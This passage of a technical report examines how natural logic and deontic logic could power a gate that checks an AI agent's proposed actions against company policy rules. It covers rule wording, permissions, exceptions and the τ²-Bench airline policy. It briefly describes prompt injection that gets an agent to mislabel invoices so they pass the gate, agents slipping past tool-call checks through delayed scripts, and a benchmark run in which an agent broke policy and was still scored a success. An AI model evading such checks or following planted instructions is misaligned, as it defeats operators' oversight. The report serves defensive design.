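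The checker could also narrow the rule before replacing "no". Each narrowing then occurs within the scope of "no" and contributes ⊏, as in the monotonicity calculus. Replacing "no" with "some" contributes negation (⋏), and ⊏ ⋈ ⋏ gives ∣. Narrowing "some agent" to "the agent" leaves this relation unchanged.

MacCartney and Manning work through an example that resembles a rule and a violation, with the premise "We were not permitted to smoke" and the conclusion "We smoked Cuban cigars". They classify "permitted to" as a phrase that implies nothing when affirmed (people allowed to smoke may not do so) and implies non-performance when denied. Deleting the phrase therefore gives ⊐, which "not" reverses to ⊏, so "We were not permitted to smoke" entails "We did not smoke". Deleting "not" produces alternation, and inserting "Cuban cigars" preserves it. The derivation is correct only if people never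 do what they are not permitted to do. Real smokers sometimes do, but a gate needs this assumption when it compares an action with a world in which everyone obeys.

### A vaguer description

Suppose the action description is instead "The agent sends a file to Acme", and that the company keeps its customer records as files.

| Edit | Sentence reached | Step | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
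| no → some | Some agent sends customer records to an outside company | ⋏ | ⋏ |
| customer records → a file | Some agent sends a file to an outside company | ⊏ | ⌣ |
| an outside company → Acme | Some agent sends a file to Acme | ⊐ | # |
| some agent → the agent | The agent sends a file to Acme | ⊐ | # |

"File" is broader than "customer records", so the second edit widens the sentence and changes its relation to the rule from negation to cover. At least one of the two must be true, because an agent that breaks the rule also sends a file to an outside company. But both can be true, since the file might be a brochure, so they no longer conflict. Narrowing the company to Acme then removes the guarantee that at least one is true. The join table now allows five relations, and a program that follows MacCartney records them all as #, so it reaches no verdict.

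"Neutral" is the right answer for these two sentences, but the file may still be the March invoices. The table shows that each phrase in the description must be at least as specific as the matching phrase in the rule, because once "some" has replaced "no", a conflict remains through any number of narrowings but usually disappears at the first widening. Extra detail, such as "at noon" in the Acme description, does no harm because it only narrows the description. Leaving out a restriction is a widening, so if the rule forbids sending records "without written approval" and the description doesn't mention approval, the checker has to delete that phrase and finds no conflict.

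### Limits of the method

Of the 49 joins, 17 leave more than one relation open. Independence is among the possibilities in all 17, so MacCartney treats them as #. In his program, # can therefore mean either that two sentences are independent or that their relation is unknown. Further edits can't recover the lost information. In computer experiments that picked relations at random, it took only five joins on average before all seven relations were possible. The edits that take a rule to an action aren't random, though. The Acme derivation has four joins and loses nothing essential, because every edit after the first is a narrowing.

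The order of the edits can also change the result. MacCartney tried all six orders of a three-edit problem about a doctor who "didn't hesitate to recommend Prozac" and got the same result each time. A seven-edit problem went from "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" to "James Dean didn't dance without pants". Two orders gave entailment, but a third passed through "James Dean did refuse not to move without blue jeans" and ended with all seven relations possible. That result is uninformative but not false, and MacCartney found no example of the method giving a false one.

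MacCartney and Manning also acknowledge that the method has no general way to combine premises. It can treat a simple fact such as "Acme is an outside company" as a relation between phrases, but it can't combine "If a client has opted out, no agent emails the client" with "The client has opted out" to conclude that no agent emails the client.

De Morgan's laws for quantifiers are another gap. They state, for example, that "Not all birds fly" is equivalent to "Some birds do not fly". MacCartney reports that all six orders of the three edits leave the relation between these sentences undetermined. This would affect ordinary requirements. "Every attachment is encrypted" plainly conflicts with "Some attachment is unencrypted", but the method can't show it:

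- If the checker replaces "every" with "some" first, it gets ⊏. Replacing "encrypted" with "unencrypted" is a negation, which "some" turns into cover, and ⊏ ⋈ ⌣ leaves five relations open.
- If it replaces "encrypted" first, "every" turns the negation into alternation, and ∣ ⋈ ⊏ leaves the same five relations open.

Naming the attachment solves the problem. "Every attachment is encrypted" entails "Attachment 12 is encrypted", which is the negation of "Attachment 12 is unencrypted", so joining the two relations gives alternation. The operator could also reword the rule as "No attachment is unencrypted", which lets the checker start by replacing "no" with "some".

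Finally, MacCartney and Manning have no proof that the method is sound. An anonymous reviewer of their paper imagined an adverb, "X-ly", that adds nothing to a sentence's meaning but reverses the direction of entailment. Deleting "X-ly" first and then replacing "runs" with "moves" gives the result that "John runs X-ly" entails "John moves", but making the same edits in the opposite order gives the result that "John moves" entails "John runs X-ly". At least one of these results must be wrong. MacCartney knows of no such word in any language, but he can only hypothesize that none exists. He also argues that a proof would miss the purpose of natural logic, because the results depend on judgments that are hard to formalize, such as whether three counts as "several".

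### Icard's reconstruction

A proof can still cover the steps that follow those judgments. In *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, Icard (2012) rebuilt the method as an extension of the monotonicity calculus. He replaced the long list of possible projection patterns with a few classes of functions, defined by what they do to "or" and "and". For example, "no" is anti-additive, which means *f*(*x* ∪ *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∩ *f*(*y*). So "No agent emails or uploads the file" is true exactly when "No agent emails the file" and "No agent uploads the file" are both true.

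This property explains an entry in the projection table. If *x* and *y* together cover everything, then

$$f(x) \cap f(y) \;=\; f(x \cup y) \;=\; f(U) \;=\; \varnothing$$

The last step holds because *f*(*U*) would mean that nothing is true of any agent, which is impossible if there are agents. Cover therefore becomes alternation under "no". For example, "No file is encrypted" and "No file is unencrypted" can't both be true if there are files. "Every" preserves alternation because it has a different property in its verb phrase, *f*(*x* ∩ *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∩ *f*(*y*).

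Icard also loosened the seven relations so that they can overlap. In his version, # holds between any two phrases, so it conveys no information and no longer means that they are independent. He then proved that the extended calculus is sound if the starting relations are true and each word is assigned the right class. "X-ly" is not a counterexample, because a word that leaves every meaning unchanged also leaves the direction of entailment unchanged. Like the theorems for the monotonicity calculus, this one applies only once the sentence's grammatical structure is settled. Icard gives no separate rules for insertion and deletion, but replacing a phrase with its negation has the same effect as inserting "not".

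His reply is partial because the calculus is still incomplete. It can't derive "No job is dangerous" from "Every job is safe", and it fails in the same way on the encrypted attachments. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) proposes a small extension for such cases, adding "joint" projection tables that cover a change of quantifier and a change in its argument as a single step. The checker can then get negation between "every … encrypted" and "some … unencrypted" without a join that loses the information.

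*Synthetic logic* (Djalali, 2014) examines the join table on its own. Djalali took the joins that give a single informative relation, added rules such as "if *x* excludes *y*, then *y* excludes *x*", and proved the resulting system complete for relations between phrases. The system also has a rule that lets anything follow from inconsistent facts. If an operator listed a contractor both as an outside company and as something that excludes outside companies, the system could derive a conflict between any action and any policy. The facts would need a consistency check before the gate went into use.

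Exclusion can also be expressed as containment, because *x* excludes *y* exactly when *x* lies inside the complement of *y*. A gate could therefore check whether the rule entails "The agent does not email the March invoices to Acme". But Icard points out that this version would need the same new classes of functions. "Some" and "at least two" have the same monotonicity profile but treat exclusion differently. If there are any files, at least one of "Some file is encrypted" and "Some file is unencrypted" must be true. But with only one file of each kind, "At least two files are encrypted" and "At least two files are unencrypted" are both false.

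Icard also shows that a sound calculus can miss a conclusion by taking a bad route. "Some squid" entails "some cephalopod" in one replacement, but a checker that goes through "some octopus" reaches # and can't recover the entailment. The Acme derivation has the same weakness. If the checker replaces "customer records" with "a file" and then "a file" with "the March invoices", it gets cover and then #, and misses the violation that the direct replacement finds. A single route that ends in a conflict is therefore enough to block an action, provided the parse and the facts are right, but a route that ends in # is only weak evidence that the action is allowed.

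## Writing rules and actions as sentences that can be compared

The company wrote "No agent may send", but the Acme derivation started from "No agent sends". Dropping "may" turned a norm, a rule about what people or programs must, may or must not do, into a statement of fact. The Acme email breaks the norm without making it false, but it does make the statement false.

MacCartney and Manning's smoking example ignores this difference. Their method treats "He wasn't permitted to live" in the same way and infers that he didn't live, which is reasonable because whoever refused permission presumably made sure he died. In the smoking example, where cigars are forbidden, the derivation is right only if "contradiction" means "violation", which is what a gate checks for.

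### A world in which everyone complies

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a standard way to make this reading precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out an approach in which a norm describes a set of acceptable worlds, where everyone does everything that the norms of our own world require. Our world may not be one of them, because people often fail to do what is obligatory, whereas whatever is necessary is true. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, permissible if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none.

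Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found a way to write this with ordinary necessity (□) and one special sentence, *d*, which stands for "everyone meets every demand in force". "*p* is obligatory" then abbreviates □(*d* → *p*). Let *r* be the company's rule written as a statement and *a* the description of the Acme email. The norm gives □(*d* → *r*), and the prover shows that *r* and *a* can't both be true, so

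$$\Box(d \to r),\quad \Box\neg(r \land a)\;\;\vdash\;\;\Box(d \to \neg a)$$

The email is therefore forbidden. If the agent sends it anyway, *a* is true and *d* must be false (given that whatever is necessary is true). This means someone has failed to meet a demand, which doesn't contradict the norm itself.

The logic also assumes that *d* is possible. If two rules can't both be obeyed, *d* is impossible, so □(*d* → *p*) holds for every *p*, and everything becomes both obligatory and forbidden. A prover that pooled all the rules would then block every action. MacCartney and Manning's method can't combine premises, which helps here. A gate that compares an action with one rule at a time would find only the particular conflicts and could send them to a person.

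The philosophers Dubislav and Jørgensen proposed a similar recasting in the 1930s. According to Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, they took a command, found the statement that is true when someone obeys it, used ordinary logic to draw conclusions from that statement, and turned each conclusion back into a command. A gate that checks prohibitions can skip the last step because it only has to detect a conflict between the action and the rule.

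Recasting rules as sentences takes some care. MacCartney and Manning treat auxiliary verbs as if they added nothing to a sentence, so that "is sleeping" equals "sleeps". If a checker did the same with "may", it would turn "Agents may issue refunds" into "Agents issue refunds" and find a violation whenever an agent issued none. "May not" is ambiguous, because "Agents may not answer on Sundays" can either forbid agents from answering or excuse them from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a duty not to light a candle from a duty to see to it that the candle stays unlit. An agent that leaves customer records in a public folder has not disclosed them itself, but it has broken a rule to keep them from being disclosed. An operator has to settle these points once for each rule.

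Some rules apply only after a breach, so they never apply in a world where everyone complies. For example, "An agent that sends records to the wrong company must tell the security team" requires nothing in that world, because no agent sends records to the wrong company. In Roderick Chisholm's classic 1963 puzzle of this kind, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and he ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go. The most direct translation into standard deontic logic implies both that Jones ought to tell them and that he ought not to.

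One response is to rank possible worlds from better to worse and evaluate a conditional duty in the best worlds where its condition holds. The duty to tell the security team is then evaluated in the best worlds where the records have already gone astray. A gate using this approach would treat past events as fixed and check only whether the next action complies.

### Prohibitions, obligations and permissions

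Exclusion is symmetric, so for a prohibition a prover should reach the same verdict whether it starts from the rule or the action. Direction matters for obligations and permissions, where the useful test is whether the sentence describing the agent's action entails the sentence taken from the rule. The table starts from the action throughout. Under default-allow, an action goes ahead unless the gate finds a reason to stop it. Under default-deny, it goes ahead only if some permission covers it.

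| Rule as a statement | Compared with | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral, default-allow | Neutral, default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: "No agent sends customer records to an outside company" | the proposed action | ask a person (probable error) | block | allow | look for a permission |
| Obligation: "The agent attaches a receipt" | the full record, including the proposed action | duty met | block | allow, with the duty still open | ask a person |
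| Permission: "A support agent issues a refund of up to $50" | the proposed action | allow, unless another rule blocks it | same as neutral | allow | block or ask a person |

A verdict of entailment for a prohibition would point to a mistake in the parse or the facts, because a single action can't establish that no agent anywhere sends customer records. Contradicting a permission is not in itself a violation. An $80 refund contradicts a permission to refund up to $50, but this shows only that the permission doesn't cover it.

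*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses a formal policy language that also has three classes of action: explicitly permitted, explicitly prohibited, and "underspecified", which means neither. Harders and Inclezan had earlier given planning agents a Safe mode, which first maximizes the share of explicitly permitted actions, and a Normal mode, which first looks for the shortest plan. Both modes exclude prohibited actions but can include underspecified ones, so a default-deny gate is stricter than either. Standard deontic logic has no class for underspecified actions because it defines "permissible" as "not forbidden", which allows them by default.

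Since "neutral" can also result from a vague description or a missed proof, the choice of default matters. A missed conflict under default-allow lets a violation through, and nobody may notice, whereas a missed permission under default-deny stops a legitimate action, and somebody will probably complain. That favours default-deny for dangerous tools, although missed conflicts are still a problem there. For example, if a company permits its agents to email clients but forbids them to email passwords, the permission covers an email to a client that contains a password, and only the prohibition can stop it.

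### Why obligations need a full record

Tummala and Inclezan define an agent's actions at a given moment as compliant with its obligations if they include every required action and none that the agent must refrain from. A gate can therefore test a single action against a prohibition, but it has to test an obligation against everything the agent does at that moment.

Under the rule "Every refund email must include a receipt", the sentence "The agent emails a refund notice to the client" gets a neutral verdict even if the email has no receipt, because the sentence doesn't mention one. The prover can find the breach only if it is also given the sentence "The agent attaches no receipt". Logs rarely contain such sentences, because they list what happened. The gate therefore has to treat its list as complete and infer that anything missing from it did not happen. This is safe for attachments, since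 an email call lists all of them, but riskier for a whole working session, where one gap in the log would make a duty the agent carried out look like a breach.

Checking many real rules requires the longer record. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files for AI agents in 64 popular code repositories and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. About 16% of these depend on the order of several events or on the flow of data between them, as in "Run the full test suite before committing", and 81% of the repositories have at least one such rule. Language models did most of the labelling, and human annotators checked a sample of 100 statements.

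A gate also can't catch an agent that ignores a complaint, because it runs only when the agent proposes an action. If a duty must be met before a particular act, the operator can rewrite it as a rule that prohibits the act until the duty is met. The ActPlane system does this with the testing rule by blocking any commit unless the test command has already run successfully. A duty with no such act, such as "Answer every complaint", needs a check at its deadline or an engine that computes which actions the agent still has to take.

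### "Must" and the letter

The last step of Dubislav and Jørgensen's procedure turns a derived statement back into a command. Ross raised a famous objection to this step in *Imperatives and logic* (1941). "You post the letter" entails "You post the letter or burn it", so the procedure derives "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!" Aloni and Ciardelli say in *A Semantics for Imperatives* (2011) that if this inference held, someone told to post the letter would be justified in burning it. Hansen adds that any behaviour, even the worst, satisfies infinitely many commands derived this way.

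Treating "must" as monotone produces such conclusions freely. From "The agent must email the receipt to the client", a prover can derive "The agent must send the receipt to someone", and an agent that sends it to a stranger meets the derived duty. In deontic logic the same principle takes the form of an inheritance rule:

$$\text{if } A \to B \text{ is a theorem, then so is } OA \to OB$$

where *OA* means that *A* is obligatory. Some logicians see nothing wrong with the result. Føllesdal and Hilpinen found it no more paradoxical than the fact that "*p* or *q*" follows from *p*, and Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic, first called it odd and later changed his mind. Hector-Neri Castañeda put the oddity down to conversation, since nobody who knew that John had to mail the letter would report only that he had to mail it or burn it.

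Others give up the inheritance rule or restrict it. Sven Danielsson proposed inferring *OA* from *O*(*A* & *B*) only where *A* and *B* are suitably independent. Hansen shows that the paradox returns as soon as the person has one unrelated duty, such as a duty to write the letter. He also shows that the restriction blocks the step from "Stealing is forbidden" to "Stealing while being a reader of Proust is forbidden". A gate depends on that step more than on any other, because it applies general prohibitions to particular actions, so losing the step would be worse than keeping Ross's paradox.

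Hansen prefers to keep the rule and clarify what "obligatory" means. On one of the two readings he recommends, *OA* means that *A* is necessary for satisfying all the demands of some authority. Posting or burning the letter is necessary in that sense, because someone who does neither has not posted it. It isn't sufficient, so burning the letter doesn't count as complying.

On this reading, a gate can treat "must" as monotone when checking for breaches. An agent that sends the receipt to nobody breaks the derived duty and therefore the original one. But meeting a derived duty doesn't prove compliance, so the gate has to compare the record with the rule as the operator wrote it before reporting "duty met". The same caution applies to rules that join two demands. In Ota Weinberger's example, a duty to leave the window closed and play the piano implies a duty to play the piano, although playing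 with the window open might be forbidden. Similarly, an agent that must encrypt a file and send it to the auditor must also, by the inheritance rule, send it to the auditor. If the gate certified compliance by checking only that the file was sent, it would pass an unencrypted file.

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox shows why the direction of comparison matters too. Suppose Jones must help Smith, who has been robbed. Then Smith has been robbed in every acceptable world, so the robbery counts as obligatory. Likewise, "The agent deletes the records that a contractor leaked" entails that a contractor leaked records, so a gate that approved whatever the rule's statement entails would approve the leak. The table avoids this by requiring the conduct to entail the rule's statement.

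### "May" and the free choice of permission

Permissions cause a related problem, which von Wright named the paradox of free choice permission. "You may go to the beach or to the cinema" normally tells the listener that either is fine. Classical deontic logic doesn't support that inference, because the sentence is true there if just one of the two outings is acceptable. Adding the inference as an axiom makes matters worse, as Kamp (1974), in *Free Choice Permission*, is credited with showing. Aloni, in *fc disjunction in state-based semantics*, gives his argument in three lines, where ◇ means "it is permissible that":

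1. ◇*p* (the assumption)
2. ◇(*p* ∨ *q*) (because "may" is monotone)
3. ◇*q* (by free choice)

One permission would then permit everything. Natural logic replacements can lead to the same disaster:

1. Agents may share records within the company.
2. Agents may share records. (widening the verb phrase)
3. Agents may share records with Acme. (applying the permission to a special case)

Each step is correct on one meaning of "may" but not on the other. In the weak sense, "may *p*" means that *p* happens in at least one acceptable world, so a broader phrase can replace *p*. In the strong sense, it means that doing *p* always leads to an acceptable world, so a narrower phrase can replace *p*, which makes strong permission antitone. The table's test for permissions relies on the strong sense, because it allows a $30 refund as a special case of refunds up to $50. A gate that uses this test must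 never widen a permission before applying it.

Philosophers and linguists disagree about where the free choice inference comes from. *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission* (Schulz, 2005) derives it from the assumptions that the speaker follows the usual maxims of conversation and knows which obligations and permissions are in force. Supporters of this kind of account cite negated sentences such as "No one is allowed to eat the cake or the ice cream", which forbids each dessert. If free choice were built into the sentence's meaning, the sentence would deny only that anyone may choose freely between the two.

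Aloni instead treats the inference as semantic and accepts only a restricted version of step 2. She argues that such a system can also handle negation, and cites experiments in which people processed free choice readings as quickly as literal ones. *Free choice permission is strong permission* (Asher and Bonevac, 2005) also locates the inference in the meaning of "may", but treats it as defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel it.

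A gate can be built before this dispute is settled. All sides agree that "No agent may email or phone the client" forbids both, so in a prohibition "may" can still pass down the minus from "no". In a permission, the gate can allow narrower actions by default unless a rule prohibits them. Permission to issue refunds then doesn't cover a refund that an agent issues to itself, as long as some rule forbids that. The gate still has to check the wording before applying the default, because "Agents may use the old portal or the new one, depending on the client's contract" offers no free choice, so a prover shouldn't split it into two permissions.

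Permissions with "and" need similar care. In Hansen's example, a traveller who may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States concludes that bringing only the liquor is fine. Weak permission supports that conclusion, but it would also let a prover infer "Agents may delete a volume" from "Agents may delete a volume and restore it from a backup".

### From a tool call to a sentence

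The Acme email might start out as a call to a function named `send_email`, with a recipient's address, a subject line, the text of the message and an attachment called `inv_0326.zip`. A short program could build the action description from these parts:

| Part of the call | What the program looks up | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| the session that made the call | which agent is running it | The agent |
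| `send_email` | the verb assigned to this function | emails |
| `inv_0326.zip` | the file's entry in the company's catalogue | the March invoices |
| the recipient's address | its owner in the list of business contacts | to Acme |

The result is "The agent emails the March invoices to Acme". The program always uses the same pattern, so somebody can check the pattern's grammatical analysis in advance, as with the rules.

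The sentence leaves out much of the call. It doesn't show whether the message contains a client's bank details or whether a second firm is receiving a copy. It also omits the number of invoices, which matters if the company limits how many records may leave in a day. A program can recover some of this by writing several sentences for one call. With two attachments and three recipients, it would write six, one for each pairing of attachment and recipient. The call is blocked if any of the six conflicts with a prohibition. A permission has to cover all six, just as Tummala and Inclezan count a compound action as explicitly permitted only if the policy permits each of its parts. Limits on quantity need a further sentence about the call as a whole, and in practice a language model has to read the free text of the message, which introduces errors of its own.

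Tense also needs attention. MacCartney and Manning assume that verb form matters little to inference, and participants in the benchmark task they worked on were told to ignore tense. Ignoring tense helps match a rule that uses "sends" with a description that uses "will send". But it is dangerous in a record of approvals, where "The manager approved the refund" and "The manager will approve the refund" should lead to different decisions.

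### Who writes the description

The gate exists because the agent may be wrong or under someone else's influence. The agent's description of its own action may therefore be unreliable, even though the agent could easily write one in English and often knows more about the task than a fixed program does. Attackers can plant instructions in the web pages and emails that agents read (a technique called prompt injection). An agent that follows such instructions might call the March invoices "a product brochure". The prover would then find no conflict, and the gate would let the agent send the invoices.

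Zheng and colleagues face a similar problem with rules. Of the 1,127 policies in their study that a computer system could in principle observe, only 26.4% name every command and path they involve. The others use phrases like "the test suite", which have to be matched to specific commands or paths in each project. In the ActPlane system, the agent does this matching. As a safeguard, a privileged process loads the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions to them but can't weaken them.

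The same principle would work for descriptions. Trusted code, outside the agent's control, writes the sentences that can get an action allowed. The agent may add its own sentences, but they can only help block an action. If the agent says that the archive contains passport scans, the gate can use that information, but if the agent says that the archive is harmless, the gate ignores it. Trusted code also must not rely on text that the agent chose, such as a file name, and should take the label from the catalogue or the file's contents.

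### What a command does once it runs

Even an accurate description of a tool call can miss what happens next. An agent may write a script that commits code to the project's repository and run it an hour later. The later call contains only the script's name, so its description would be "The agent runs a script", which is neutral with respect to a rule about commits. Zheng and colleagues give this example of what checks on tool calls miss. Their system, ActPlane, therefore enforces rules inside the operating system, which registers each program that starts, each file a program opens and each network connection, whether or not the agent asked for it directly. In their tests on compliance with project rules, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, which included filters on prompts and on tool calls. It slowed agents' ordinary work by 1.9%.

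A natural logic gate could take its action descriptions from these events instead of from the tool call. "The agent's script starts a commit" would conflict with a rule against untested commits if, according to the record, no tests have run. But most events at this level aren't described in the terms a policy uses. The operating system registers that a program sent data to a numerical address, and it takes a lot of work to get from that to "emails the March invoices to Acme". ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, and an agent that used its own version control program could get around a rule that looks for the usual one by name.

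A gate would probably need both sources, because the tool call describes an email better and the operating system describes a script better. A check on the tool call also comes before anything has happened, whereas by the time the operating system sees a script reach a forbidden step, the script's earlier steps have already taken effect.

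## Which rule wordings the method can and cannot handle

The company's rule about customer records is unusually easy to check because it is a single ban in one sentence, and nothing else in the policy changes its meaning. Many rules are harder to check. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents in simulated customer-service conversations, is a convenient sample because the benchmark includes its policies in full. The policy covers booking, changing and cancelling flights, and compensation for cancelled or delayed ones.

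### Counting the rules in an airline policy

The table groups the policy's rules by the feature of their wording that causes the most trouble. The grouping and counts are original to this report.

| Wording | Example from the policy | Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified ban | "Even a human agent cannot modify the number of passengers" | covered | 9, including the next row |
| Modifier | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" | covered | (counted above) |
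| Conditional | "Cabin cannot be changed if any flight in the reservation has already been flown" | covered with an extension | 8 |
| "Unless", "except" or "other" | "Do not proactively offer a compensation unless the user explicitly asks for one" | covered with an extension | 4 |
| Threshold, total or amount | "Each reservation can have at most five passengers" | covered with an extension | 12 |
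| Order in time | "The agent must first obtain the user id from the user" | covered with an extension | 13 |
| Pronoun or defined term | "The user must provide their user id" | covered with an extension | 5 |
| Several rules together | "You should deny user requests that are against this policy" | not covered | 4 |
| Vague word | "Do not add checked bags that the user does not need" | not covered | 2 |

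"Covered" means that a prover can compare the rule, recast as a statement, with the description of a single action. The prover still needs facts about words, as in the Acme case. "Covered with an extension" means that someone has to reword the rule first, or that trusted code has to look up an earlier event, a status, a total or the like and put it into a sentence. For the remaining rules, the prover lacks a reasoning step or needs a fact that nobody can supply.

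Of the 57 rules, the method covers nine, covers 42 with an extension and does not cover six. A list and the line that introduces it count as one rule, and sentences that only describe data, prices or consequences don't count. Many rules have more than one difficulty, so another reader might put some of them in a different row. Most such moves would be among the five middle rows, which all have the same verdict.

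The method handles about one rule in six on its own. For most of the others, the prover performs the final comparison, but the result also depends on the rewording and the lookups, which the soundness theorems don't cover.

### Conditions and exceptions within a sentence

MacCartney and Manning's method can't combine a conditional rule with the fact that its condition holds. The usual workaround is to move the condition into a noun phrase, so the cabin rule becomes "No agent changes the cabin of a reservation that has a flown flight". Trusted code looks up the reservation and, if one of its flights has departed, writes "The agent changes the cabin of a reservation that has a flown flight". The comparison is then as simple as in the Acme case.

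"Only if" works in a similar way. The airline policy allows compensation only if the customer is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business class. It also forbids compensating a regular member who has no insurance and flies economy or basic economy. Since the policy has just three membership levels and three cabin classes, these two statements are the same rule. A prover that relies on joins would have trouble proving them equivalent because it has difficulty with De Morgan's laws. But a gate needs only one of them, and the ban is more convenient because an action description can contradict it directly.

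"Unless" means roughly "if not", so the rule about offering compensation becomes "No agent offers compensation that the user has not asked for". An action description contradicts this rule only if it states that the user hasn't asked, so a program has to search the conversation for a request. If the program misses a request phrased in an unusual way, the gate blocks a legitimate offer.

"Except" poses a subtler problem because it can imply a permission as well as a ban. If "No agent sends customer records to anyone except an external auditor" is only a ban, "external auditor" has positive polarity, like "written approval" in the company's softened rule. A broader phrase can replace it, so the rule entails "No agent sends customer records to anyone except an auditor". But most readers would also conclude that agents may send records to external auditors, and that permission doesn't extend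 to auditors in general. An operator who means both the ban and the permission should write two rules.

Exceptions are common in careful prose such as contracts. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs 607 non-disclosure agreements with 17 fixed statements, for example that some obligations may survive the end of the agreement. Annotators marked each statement as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned by each contract. Koreeda and Manning also looked for what they call negation by exception, in which a contract bans something in general and then exempts a particular case. One contract, for instance, forbids disclosure to any person or entity "except its employees or partners". The ban and the exception were in the same sentence or list item in 12% of the contract-statement pairs. In 7% they were apart, sometimes by several pages, and 44% of the contracts had at least one such case.

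Koreeda and Manning's best neural model often missed the effect of an exception. On each statement's rarer verdict, the model was right 77% of the time without an exception in the same passage and 40% with one. Its accuracy on those verdicts was 72% without a distant exception and zero with one. These drops rest on few cases, because the test used only 61 contracts and the rarer verdict made up 6% or 7% of the cases with exceptions. Today's models are also far stronger than a 2021 one. How often exceptions occur matters more here than the model's accuracy, because a gate that compares an action with one sentence at a time will miss an exception on another page, however good its prover is.

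### Exceptions elsewhere in the policy

"Monotone" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the monotonicity calculus it describes a position in a sentence. Logicians also call a whole consequence relation monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion:

$$\Gamma \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \models \varphi$$

Here Γ is a set of premises, φ a conclusion and ψ any further sentence. The word "no" is antitone in both its positions, but reasoning with "no" is still monotonic in the second sense. If a prover can derive that no agent emails the March invoices to Acme, it can still derive this after more premises are added.

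A later sentence in a policy can make an exception to an earlier rule. The airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, but a few lines later it allows cabin changes on all reservations, "including basic economy". If the prover's facts list a cabin change as a way of modifying a flight, the prover derives from the ban that no agent changes the cabin on a basic economy flight. A human employee would drop that conclusion on reading the later sentence, but the prover keeps it. A gate in which bans always override permissions would block a change that the policy explicitly allows.

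*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) describes a structure for defeasible reasoning, which is reasoning that can withdraw a conclusion. Each observation and reason for acting becomes an argument, and the structure records which arguments contradict one another and which depend on others. An action is "grounded" if the argument for it still stands, along with everything that argument depends on. A rule can enter the structure as an argument against any action that would break the rule.

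In the telecom policy from the same benchmark, for example, an agent may lift a phone line's suspension once the customer has paid all overdue bills, unless the line's contract has ended. The payment is a reason to lift the suspension, but the ended contract attacks that reason, so lifting the suspension is not grounded. If someone later withdraws the attacking rule, the refusal no longer holds. Huang found a published run from the benchmark in which an agent read that a contract had ended and restored the line anyway. The benchmark scored the run as a success because it checked only the outcome.

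The structure doesn't determine which of two conflicting arguments should prevail. Huang assumes that policy rules defeat the actions they attack, but when two rules conflict, somebody has to rank them. Natural logic could do part of this, because it can show that one rule is more specific than another. A cabin change is a kind of modification, so a gate could let the permission to change cabins override the general ban on modifications. But if one rule forbids sending records abroad and another permits sending them to auditors, neither is more specific. If the auditor is abroad, the gate would have to refer the case to a person.

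The alternative is to move every exception into the rule it limits, as in "No agent modifies a basic economy flight except by changing its cabin". Monotonic reasoning is then enough, provided someone finds every exception and searches again whenever the policy changes. The search can be laborious. In 28% of Koreeda and Manning's pairs, the evidence for the verdict was spread over separate parts of the contract.

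### Numbers, time and reference

Natural logic can handle simple thresholds. "At most five" entails "at most six" and excludes "at least six", so a checker with a table of numerals can find the conflict between the five-passenger limit and a booking for six people. Natural logic can't calculate totals or amounts by itself. For example, the policy sets compensation for a delayed flight at $50 times the number of passengers, but the inference rules don't include multiplication. Trusted code has to calculate the permitted amount and, if the offer exceeds it, write "The agent offers more than the permitted amount". The prover then adds so little that comparing the two numbers directly would work as well.

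A gate can check a rule about order in time against the record if the rule requires something to have happened before an action. Most of the airline policy's 13 rules about order are of this kind. For example, the agent must have confirmed the facts before it offers compensation. A gate can't enforce a rule that requires something to happen after an action, such as Huang's example "perform a diagnostic after every repair", or the airline's requirement that a fixed message to the customer follow every transfer to a human agent.

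Pronouns cause trouble because a replacement can break the link between a pronoun and the person it refers to. If a prover ignored "their" in "The user must provide their user id", it would accept someone else's ID. Since each conversation has only one user, trusted code can prevent this by putting in the user's name, as in "Ms Lee must provide Ms Lee's user ID". But in "No agent shares a client's file with another client without their consent", even a careful reader can't be sure whose consent the rule requires. The operator has to decide that before a prover can use the rule.

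Definitions can help a prover or cause errors. The airline policy defines basic economy as "its own class, completely distinct from" economy. A prover that treated "basic" as an ordinary restrictive modifier, like "written" in "written approval", would conclude that every basic economy passenger is an economy passenger and approve a free checked bag for a regular member in basic economy, who isn't entitled to one. To prevent this, the definition has to override the modifier rule. Koreeda and Manning expected references to definitions to make their model less accurate, but it did no worse on contracts that had them (93% correct on the more common verdict, against 91% without). They had no such contracts with the rarer verdict, so the result covers only the more common one.

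### Rules that interact, and vague words

Rules that are each clear can be ambiguous when combined. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the benchmark's airline and retail policies for points where a competent agent could defend more than one action. The airline policy had 15 such loopholes and the retail policy had two. Under the airline policy, an agent may not modify a basic economy flight, but it may upgrade the cabin and may modify flights in other cabins. The policy leaves open whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy reservation and then modify its flights.

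A gate that checks one action at a time would allow both steps, because the upgrade is permitted and the reservation is no longer basic economy by the second step. Each derivation would be valid, but the gate would have allowed the workaround without anyone noticing that this was an open question. People disagree on the answer. Cao reports that the benchmark's next release permits the workaround in one task and refuses it in another, although the same clause governs both.

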